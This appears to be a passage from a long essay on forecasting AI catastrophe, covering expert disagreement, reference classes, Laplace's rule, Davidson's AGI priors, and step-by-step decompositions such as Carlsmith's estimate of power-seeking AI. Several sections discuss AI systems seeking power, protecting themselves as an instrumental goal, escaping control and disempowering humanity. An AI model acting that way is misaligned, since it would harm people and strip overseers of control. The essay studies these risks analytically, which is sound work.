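The camps were much closer on some questions about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. They also gave similar odds that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

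| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned, median | Skeptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned side puts most of the danger in this century, while skeptics spread it over many centuries. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Some of the agreement between the groups comes from the broader list of outcomes, though. For AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100, the median forecast was still 12 percent among concerned participants and 0.02 percent among skeptics.

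These dates reflected different ideas about how to reason. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They thought extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and no demonstration. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and thought survival would require a long series of things to go right. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that humans will live safely alongside something much smarter than they are.

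### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Another possibility is that skeptics in the wider field haven't studied the subject. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of those he invited. Respondents rated their familiarity with various concepts and their agreement with nine statements, but gave no probabilities. One concept was "instrumental convergence", the idea that acquiring resources and protecting itself would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

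People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

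Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the skepticism. But people may go into safety research because they are already worried, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came through a single fellowship in Cambridge. In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their views shifted only slightly toward concern, too little to show that the reading had any effect. A short passage is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics only need to hear the case.

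### Competing explanations

Suppose the camps differ only in their priors, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence. New evidence should then multiply their odds by the same factor and leave them still disagreeing. Under Bayes' rule, that factor is how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence ten times likelier in a world headed for catastrophe would take a skeptic from 0.12 to about 1.2 percent and a concerned participant from 20 to about 71 percent, more than tripling the gap in percentage points. Bringing the skeptic up to 20 percent would take evidence about 200 times likelier in that world. On this account, eight weeks of talk without much new evidence should have changed little, as happened.

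If people enter the field because they already worry about AI, their concern should come before their expertise and go along with other traits. In the tournament, about 42 percent of experts and 9 percent of superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. Participants who gave high odds of an AI disaster also tended to give high odds of biological and nuclear disasters, which suggests that their forecasts reflect a general outlook as well as views about AI. Superforecasters were also selected, in their case for accuracy on short-range questions, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy.

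If social pressure makes people conform, their private answers should differ from their public ones, and they should change their views when their friends do. The importance each camp gave to its own side's opinions fits this explanation, but it fits trust in good judges equally well. Comparing anonymous forecasts with signed ones would help to separate the two. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation for the disagreement in the tournament: people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon show whether they were wrong. The paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The overestimate does suggest a bias, but the extreme long-range forecasts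 are weaker evidence, since anyone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive with much stronger AI would forecast the same way.

If the camps apply different burdens of proof, they should respond to different kinds of evidence. The collaboration's conditional forecasts support this. A positive finding from METR would raise the median skeptic's forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most careful thinkers accepted would cut the median concerned participant's forecast from 25 to 2 percent but leave the median skeptic's unchanged. However, these are only participants' predictions of how they would change their own forecasts. Concerned participants had mostly expected new policies to make little difference to theirs, but several then lowered them because of policy news.

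### Aumann's theorem

A mathematical result gives us reason to find lasting disagreement strange. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior and update by Bayes' rule must give an event the same probability once their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

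Aumann's proof represents a person's information as a division of all possible worlds into cells. The person knows which cell the true world is in but can't tell the worlds within a cell apart. If two people's probabilities for an event, q₁ and q₂, are common knowledge, then some set of worlds M consists entirely of the first person's cells, in each of which that person would say q₁. Averaging over those cells gives q₁ as the probability of the event given M. M also consists entirely of the second person's cells, in each of which that person would say q₂, so the probability given M is q₂ as well. With a shared prior, the event has only one probability given M, so q₁ = q₂.

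John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that, if there are finitely many cells, the two people will eventually agree just by announcing their probabilities back and forth, without exchanging reasons.

The people in these studies don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their priors appear to differ, which the permissive subjective view of probability doesn't count as irrational. They also don't update like Bayesians. Rosenberg and colleagues had to discard 13 conditional forecasts, about 2 percent of the total, because they were incoherent. They also asked about a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe in that scenario at 37 percent when given ten minutes to think, and at 17 percent when given about an hour. The common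 knowledge condition is closer to being met, since participants could read one another's forecasts, but the theorem also needs each person to trust that the other's number comes from sound reasoning, and many participants doubted that it did.

### Should they yield to each other?

Philosophers have asked how a reasonable person should respond when an "epistemic peer", someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter, disagrees. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally reliable in the past, but one gets $43 each and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own. Adam Elga defends a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that people who favoured their own side in every such dispute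 would gradually conclude that they were the better judge, merely because they kept siding with themselves.

Thomas Kelly disagrees, arguing in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that what people should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If one friend added correctly and the other made a mistake, their answers aren't equally well supported, and a rule that always moves both to the middle doesn't account for that. In later work he allowed that a peer's opinion is some evidence too, to be weighed with the rest. The usual reply is that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure of having added correctly. Kelly may be right about which belief has better support, but his view gives the friends little help in working out which of them made the mistake.

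It is also unclear whether the two AI camps count as peers. Elga noticed that in messy disputes, such as the abortion debate, opponents usually disagree on many connected questions too. Each then has reason to think the other a poor judge of the whole subject, and Elga's rule no longer requires them to give both views equal weight. The AI camps fit this description, since they disagree about theoretical arguments, historical parallels and whose opinion to trust. Christensen's stricter standard requires people to judge an opponent's reliability on grounds independent of the reasoning in dispute, so a skeptic couldn't dismiss alignment researchers just for relying on long theoretical arguments, and a concerned participant couldn't dismiss superforecasters just for relying on base rates. The remaining evidence is the experts' knowledge of AI and the superforecasters' short-range record, and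 neither shows who is better at questions like this one. By Christensen's standard, both camps should be less sure of their numbers than they are.

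## Where does a first number come from when nothing like it has happened?

The usual way to get a first number for something that has never happened is to choose a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and start from its base rate, the share of those cases in which the event occurred. The main weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose the class, and people can choose different ones. In the adversarial collaboration, skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived.

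### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the probability that John Smith, an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis, will live to 61. An estimate based on records of Englishmen of 50 will differ from one based on records of people with tuberculosis, and he belongs to both groups. If the insurer narrows the group until it matches him in every respect, he will be the only person in it.

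Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including the subjective one, have their own versions of the reference class problem, which philosophers usually treat as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. A subjective theory that requires beliefs to follow the evidence still leaves people to decide which frequencies to follow, and one without that requirement gives them no guidance.

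Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, replies that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". He holds that every probability comes from a prediction method, which picks out some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of events, so people should use one that is calibrated on the events they care about. An insurer, for example, can group customers in several ways and keep the grouping that predicts claims best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* likewise argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, but that purely statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. Höltgen similarly concedes that calibration is too much to hope for across a few grave decisions, such as the choice of a cancer treatment. The outcome of transformative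 AI (AI that changes society about as much as farming or industry did) is also a grave individual case.

People have put transformative AI into at least four reference classes. The most familiar is new technologies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) gives the reasoning behind it: markets find uses for an invention, regulators catch up, and new institutions absorb even abrupt changes. It also describes a rival hypothesis, a rupture in which AI systems improve themselves beyond human control. People who expect a rupture often compare AI to a more capable species meeting a less capable one.

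| Reference class | Past cases | Share that ended in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Electricity, aircraft, antibiotics and perhaps a thousand others | None |
| Predicted disasters | Forecasts of the end of the world | None |
| Economic revolutions | Farming and industry | None of two |
| A more capable species meets a less capable one | Large land animals after humans spread | About a third to nine tenths of genera died out, depending on the continent |

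The last row doesn't quite match the definition of catastrophe in the forecasting studies, because those extinctions took centuries or longer and changes in climate may have contributed to them. The row for predicted disasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correct forecast of human extinction would leave nobody to record it, and a prediction sometimes leads people to prevent the disaster, as when programmers repaired old software before the year 2000.

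Three of the four rows contain no catastrophes, but none in two cases is much weaker evidence that catastrophes are rare than none in a thousand. A forecaster needs a way to turn such a record into a probability above zero.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed one, using the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that an event has the same unknown chance p of happening in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After n trials in which the event did not happen, Bayes' rule gives each value of p a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of the event in the next trial is the weighted average of p, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

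∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

The result is the same as if someone had already seen the event happen once and fail to happen once before the first trial. After two economic revolutions without a catastrophe, the rule gives a 1 in 4 chance that the next one will be catastrophic. After a thousand technologies without a catastrophe, it gives about 1 in 1,000 for the next technology. The choice between these two classes therefore changes the answer about 250-fold, although neither contains a catastrophe.

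For several trials in a row, one multiplies the chances that the event doesn't happen. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of getting through the next k trials is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). By 2026, the world had gone 81 years without a nuclear weapon being used in war. The rule gives a probability of use within the next ten years of

1 − 82/92 ≈ 11 percent.

This figure depends on when the count begins. Here it starts just after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If 1945 is included as a year in which the event happened, the same method gives about 20 percent. The method also assumes that the chance is constant across all 81 years, although one country had nuclear weapons in 1946 and nine have them now.

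The oddest assumption is that the first year after 1945 carries a one-half chance of nuclear use, which is the average when every value of p is equally likely at the outset. At the end of 1945, the rule would therefore have given a 91 percent chance of nuclear use within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised that figure to 99 percent. After 81 years the choice of unit hardly matters, since both ten-year figures round to 11 percent, but with a short record it can determine the answer.

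### Davidson's repair

Tom Davidson ran into these problems when he tried to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Researchers had worked on AI for 64 years, counting from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, without building AGI. Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance that they would succeed by 2036. But it also implied a 91 percent chance of success in the first ten years of research, which hardly anyone would think reasonable for such an ambitious project.

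Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept Laplace's method but made its hidden choices adjustable. The user picks a start date, a definition of a trial, the probability of success in the first trial, and a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With that last number at Laplace's value of 1, which Davidson mostly uses, a first-trial probability of 1/N and n failures so far, the chance of success in the next k trials is

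k/(N + n + k − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson preferred N = 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula then gives 16/379, or about 4 percent.

Choosing N is the main task, and Davidson used four reference classes for it. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His 11 examples had taken a median of 75 years, but he had picked them from successful fields, so he adjusted the probability downward. From that class he estimated a first-year chance between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50. Technologies that transform work and society have been rarer, which suggested a chance below 1 in 130. A third class, the technologies that scientists are now trying to build, suggested a chance below 1 in 100, because a higher figure applied to all of them would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs.

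The best data were on famous mathematical conjectures, the class he considered least relevant. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that conjectures listed on Wikipedia had a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half were still unsolved after that long. That is about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in any year. Bergal warned that the list may be biased, since people may remember an old conjecture because someone solved it or because it was unusually hard.

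Within the ranges Davidson found plausible, no input affected the answer more than N, but the definition of a trial also mattered. Counting calendar years doesn't reflect how much work people do in each one, so he also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or as a 1 percent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both had been growing fast, so these definitions gave more trials per year. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent with calendar years, 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computing power. He gave each version a starting weight of 30 percent and assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that AGI can never exist. The combined estimate was 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, though other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent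 for 2036.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 explainer from the research group Epoch AI, called the method "useless" because AI research has no clear first trial. The objection has some force, but one can restate the input without mentioning a first trial. A value of 1 in 300 amounts to even odds that the project succeeds within 299 years, and people can at least argue about whether that was a sensible expectation for a research field in 1956.

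### Davidson's estimate beside the evidence of 2026

Nobody can score a forecast for 2036 yet, but some of its assumptions already look wrong. Davidson's conservative assumption for the cost of the largest training run by 2036 was $100 million, and his aggressive one was $100 billion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so OpenAI passed the conservative figure more than a decade early.

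The rate for conjectures has held up less well. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions. At the old rate of 1 in 170, about 24 of 4,000 problems would be solved in a year, so this release contained roughly ten years' worth. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's problems and Wikipedia's conjectures are different lists. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that in November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Bergal's rate summarised what human mathematicians had achieved, and it stopped being a guide once AI models began solving problems too.

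Davidson's framework can't use this kind of evidence because it counts every year without AGI as a failure, however much AI improved that year. Under the calendar-year version, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 percent in 2020 to 10/379, or 2.6 percent, by the end of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033, although Sarma and colleagues note that the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others.

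Davidson listed this weakness himself. He intended the 8 percent as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about how close AGI is. He thought such evidence would lower the figure for the next few years, because the systems of 2021 were so far from AGI. By 2026 the same kind of evidence should raise it. His estimate is still useful against people who put the chance of AGI by 2036 at well under 5 percent just because earlier efforts failed. In his framework, a figure that low also requires having expected, before anyone began, that the project would take hundreds or thousands of years.

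### Extending a trend

Forecasters can also start from a series of measurements and assume that whatever produced them will continue. This is most trustworthy when the series is long, the extension is short, and people understand why the trend has held. Davidson's assumption about the price of computing is a reasonable example. The price fell by 11 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, and he extended the fall by another two over 16 years. The trend is known to have held partly because chipmakers treated Moore's Law as a schedule.

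Even thousands of relevant cases are weak evidence about an event far larger than any of them. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the chance of an attack falls steadily as the number of deaths rises. Extending that trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extension adds seven more. If the trend bent slightly downward, the estimate would be a thousand times smaller, and the slope had varied a lot within the 50 years. If weapons improve, the estimate could also be far too low.

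For AI, the available trends mostly measure ability. Suppose that AI systems can now complete tasks that take a skilled person a day, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every six months. In a little over two years, they would be able to complete tasks that take a working month, or about 20 days. If the length doubled every nine months, this would take a little over three years. These calculations forecast what AI systems will be able to do, but they don't give the probability that anyone will be harmed.

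Forecasting a social outcome from an AI system's abilities requires knowing who will use the system, for what, and how others will respond. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when an ability first exists, probably inside one company, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Serious harm may come sooner than effects on jobs, because a system can do serious damage before many people use it.

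### Base rates against mechanisms

Psychologists say a forecast takes the outside view when it is based on how similar cases turned out, and the inside view when it is based on the details of the case at hand. The best-known argument for the outside view is a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum, and the members guessed that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had made the same guess, how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

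*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) uses this story to argue that the outside view helps most with projects unlike anything their managers have tried before. This is because people with no experience of a task are the most likely to trust their own plan. The paper also acknowledges that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new technologies. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) raises a more serious limit. The outside view rests on precedent, so it may miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedents. Evidence from railways and bridges can't show how often that happens with technologies that have no close predecessors.

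Base rates also protect people from the common mistake of thinking that ignorance justifies a probability of a few percent. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption within 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high. People who offer 5 percent for an AI catastrophe because they "can't rule it out" may be making the same mistake.

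The case for starting from the mechanism is strongest when something new changes the process that produced the historical record. In early 1940, no bomb had ever destroyed a city, and a forecaster using the history of explosives would have given such a bomb a tiny chance. That March, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out from the physics of uranium that a small amount of one isotope could do it. They were right that the bomb was possible, but their estimate of the amount needed was about a pound, roughly a hundredth of the 50 kilograms or so that a bare sphere needs. Others could test the physics behind their reasoning in a laboratory. Arguments that AI will escape human control depend on more steps, and experiments have tested fewer of them.

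Each side needs some of the other's method. Someone who puts AI in the same class as electricity assumes that people will keep deciding what it does, while someone who puts it in the same class as the arrival of humans assumes that it will pursue its own goals more capably than people can resist. Both assumptions are claims about how future AI systems will work, and a base rate can't be better supported than the claim used to choose its class.

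## Does breaking the outcome into steps give a better number?

A forecaster who distrusts every reference class can split the outcome into steps, estimate each step and multiply. Forecasters call this decomposition. The hope is that people know more about the steps than about the whole. Someone with no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is may still have a view on whether companies will want to build a certain kind of system, or whether tests would expose its faults. For an outcome that requires A, then B, then C, the rule is

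P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Every step after the first is a conditional forecast, made on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. Forgetting this can make the answer too low. Suppose a start-up has a 50 percent chance of finding investors and a 20 percent chance of ever making a profit, and can't make one without investors. Its chance of a profit given investors is 40 percent, and 0.5 × 0.4 gives the correct 20 percent. Multiplying 50 percent by 20 percent counts the risk of not finding investors twice and gives 10 percent.

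### Six steps to losing control

The best-known decomposition for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an "existential catastrophe", his term for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. People could survive such an event.

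Open Philanthropy published 12 people's reviews of the report, and most of the reviewers gave their own probabilities for the steps. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters the same questions. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's figures and with those of two reviewers who disagreed sharply, the philosopher David Thorstad and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

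| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands the use of power | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Versions that won't seek power are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
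| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| **Product of the steps** | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| **Overall estimate given** | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Another reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the total above 77 percent, nearly four million times Thorstad's figure. The shared list of steps didn't produce agreement, but it shows where people disagree, which the totals alone can't. The superforecasters gave the first three steps a combined probability of 42 percent, twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Their total is still lower, at 1 percent against his 5, because they doubted that badly behaved AI would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that people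 would fail to stop it. They were also less sure that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, which is partly an ethical question.

Carlsmith called his own total unstable. When he entered low-end and high-end values for the steps, it ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, although the revised report keeps the old figures for the steps. Raising just the two 40 percent steps to 56 percent would roughly double the total.

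### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, thinks people shouldn't estimate this way at all. In a 2016 post, he called the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy" and used a forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2 percent. Trump got through the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of getting through the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on such events, implied 74 percent.

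Yudkowsky argues that a candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, which should raise the probability of every later stage. People find it hard to adjust enough for a surprise they have only imagined. They are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100 percent, so a longer list of steps produces a lower answer. Ten steps at 80 percent each multiply to 11 percent, but if the right figure for each is 95 percent, the answer should be 60 percent. The chain also leaves out any other way of reaching the same outcome.

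Trump's victory alone doesn't show that 2 percent was wrong. The gap between 25 and 74 percent is better evidence of poor conditioning, although by then market prices also reflected months of other news.

Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics works. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.) Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had ignored other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. Before anyone called the method a fallacy, he also wanted to see more cases where it had misled people. His post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) describes Yudkowsky's target as "a way to screw up predictive modeling". That seems about right, since a careful person can try to avoid these mistakes. One reader recalled that top forecasters in the Good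 Judgment Project used the method all the time.

They are hard to avoid, though. Another reader noted that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. A forecaster with about 30 steps would have to think through such connections for each one.

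Guessing the probability of the whole outcome directly has the opposite bias. In a 1974 passage quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, Daniel Kahneman wrote that people judge a chain of events by starting from the probability of a single stage and adjusting too little, so their estimate for the whole chain is too high. For example, seven stages at 90 percent each leave only a 48 percent chance of getting through them all. Breaking the outcome into steps corrects this error but may overcorrect.

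In three cases where people gave both kinds of answer about AI, multiplying the steps gave a lower number than the direct answer. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, surveyed 42 people interested in the subject. Their average answers to six steps like Carlsmith's multiplied to 18.7 percent, while their average direct answer was 23.2 percent. Kokotajlo's steps multiplied to 44 percent, while his overall estimate was 65 percent. The superforecasters' median answers to the steps multiplied to 0.2 percent, while their median overall estimate was 1 percent. Part of the gap comes from how medians and averages behave when multiplied, and nobody knows which answers were closer to the truth, but a reader should probably treat the product as a low estimate.

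Carlsmith agreed that his figure was a lower bound. He would have added a percentage point or two for other cases, such as someone using dangerous AI by accident or building it out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He also tried a version with only three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith acknowledged that this is a weak test for bias because he had already got used to the longer version.

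### Many routes to disaster

Listing separate routes to an outcome can bias the estimate of its probability upward. Suppose someone names ten independent ways that AI could cause a disaster and gives each one 3 percent, because anything lower feels overconfident. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 percent. If the right figure for each is 0.5 percent, the total should be about 5 percent.

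Soares objected to Carlsmith's chain partly because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. A person who answers "80 percent" to five questions in a row would put the chance of disaster at 33 percent if disaster requires all five things to happen, but at 67 percent if survival requires all five. The difference comes entirely from how the list is framed. Carlsmith did restate his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe and got a matching answer, but only after deliberately making his probabilities consistent.

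### When the steps themselves are uncertain

So far each step has had a single probability. A forecaster may be unsure what that probability should be, which statisticians call parameter uncertainty. Suppose an outcome requires three steps, each with a probability of either 1 percent or 50 percent. The two values are equally likely, and knowing one step's value doesn't help predict the others. We can picture 8,000 worlds divided evenly among the eight possible combinations of values.

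| Steps at 50 percent | Worlds | Probability of the outcome | Expected number of disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,000 | 12.5% | 125 |
| Two | 3,000 | 0.25% | 7.5 |
| One | 3,000 | 0.005% | 0.15 |
| None | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

About 133 of the 8,000 worlds end in disaster, or 1.7 percent. That is the probability of disaster for someone who doesn't know which world they live in. Averaging the probabilities for each step and then multiplying the averages gives the same answer, since the average of 1 and 50 percent is 25.5 percent and 0.255³ is 1.7 percent.

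But in seven-eighths of these worlds, the probability is 0.25 percent or less. A forecaster who wants a typical value might use the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For 1 and 50 percent this is about 7 percent, and three such steps multiply to 0.035 percent. A forecaster using that figure would expect only three disasters in 8,000 worlds, because the geometric mean gives too little weight to the 1,000 dangerous worlds where nearly all the disasters happen.

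The answer also changes if the probabilities of the steps are high or low together, perhaps because all three depend on how hard AI is to control. If half the worlds have a 12.5 percent chance of disaster and the other half have almost none, the overall probability is 6.3 percent. That is nearly four times as high as before, even though the average for each step hasn't changed.

Froolow applied this kind of analysis to the survey of 42 people to estimate the probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming somebody builds AGI. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3 percent, and around one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. The essay's headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of these products, calculated on the odds, while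 their ordinary mean was 9.65 percent.

The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. Froolow borrows Scott Alexander's example, in which God tosses a coin to decide whether to create 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is 5 billion, but finding none would be no surprise. The mean is misleading here because it is a number of civilisations, while the question is whether any exist. A probability of catastrophe is already about a yes-or-no question, so this example is no reason to avoid its mean.

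Several readers made this objection, arguing that 9.65 percent was the figure to bet on. Froolow agreed that the choice of average decides whether the essay should change anyone's betting odds. The geometric mean of odds has better support as a way to combine different people's forecasts, which is a separate problem.

Other readers objected to mixing different respondents' answers. A person who is optimistic about one step tends to be optimistic about the rest, and mixing ignores this correlation. When Froolow multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the ordinary mean rose to 17.3 percent, the same effect as in the three-step example. Together, the two corrections raise the headline figure about tenfold.

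Froolow was right that the spread matters when deciding what to do. If a house has an even chance of faulty wiring, and the risk of fire this year is 50 percent with it and 1 percent without, an insurer should charge for a 25.5 percent risk, but the owner should call an electrician to check the wiring. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is probably quite safe but possibly very dangerous has a strong reason to pay for research that could tell them which.

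### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

Engineers have used decomposition on machines for decades, so we can compare some of their numbers with what happened. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the idea in nuclear power to a 1953 memo from General Electric's statistics director at the Hanford plutonium reactors. The memo described disaster as the end of a "chain of events" of small malfunctions and mistakes, and proposed to study each event separately and combine the results. Within eight months the company found it couldn't get realistic answers, because its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure and its statisticians and reactor engineers didn't know each other's fields.

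In the 1960s the industry adopted fault trees, which engineers had used on the Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward to its possible causes. The analyst multiplies the probabilities where several things must all fail, and calculates the chance of at least one failure where any one is enough. One diagram can therefore include both chains of steps and separate routes to the accident.

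Shared causes are a serious difficulty. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps and needs only one. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking down when needed, and a power supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If each pump has its own supply, both pumps stop about once in 8,300 times. If they share a supply, both stop about once in 900. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around cables. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems, which designers had intended to back each other up.

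The first full study of this kind began in 1972, when the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the commission, found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared to begin. In a short history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975, says that commission officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, and it connects this promotional role to the study's later troubles.

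The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took three years and 70 person-years of work, concluded that 100 reactors would give each American a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. It estimated the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year. American plants had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. Laplace's rule, applied to that record alone, would give a chance of roughly 1 in 200 per year, so the study's fault trees lowered the estimate a hundredfold.

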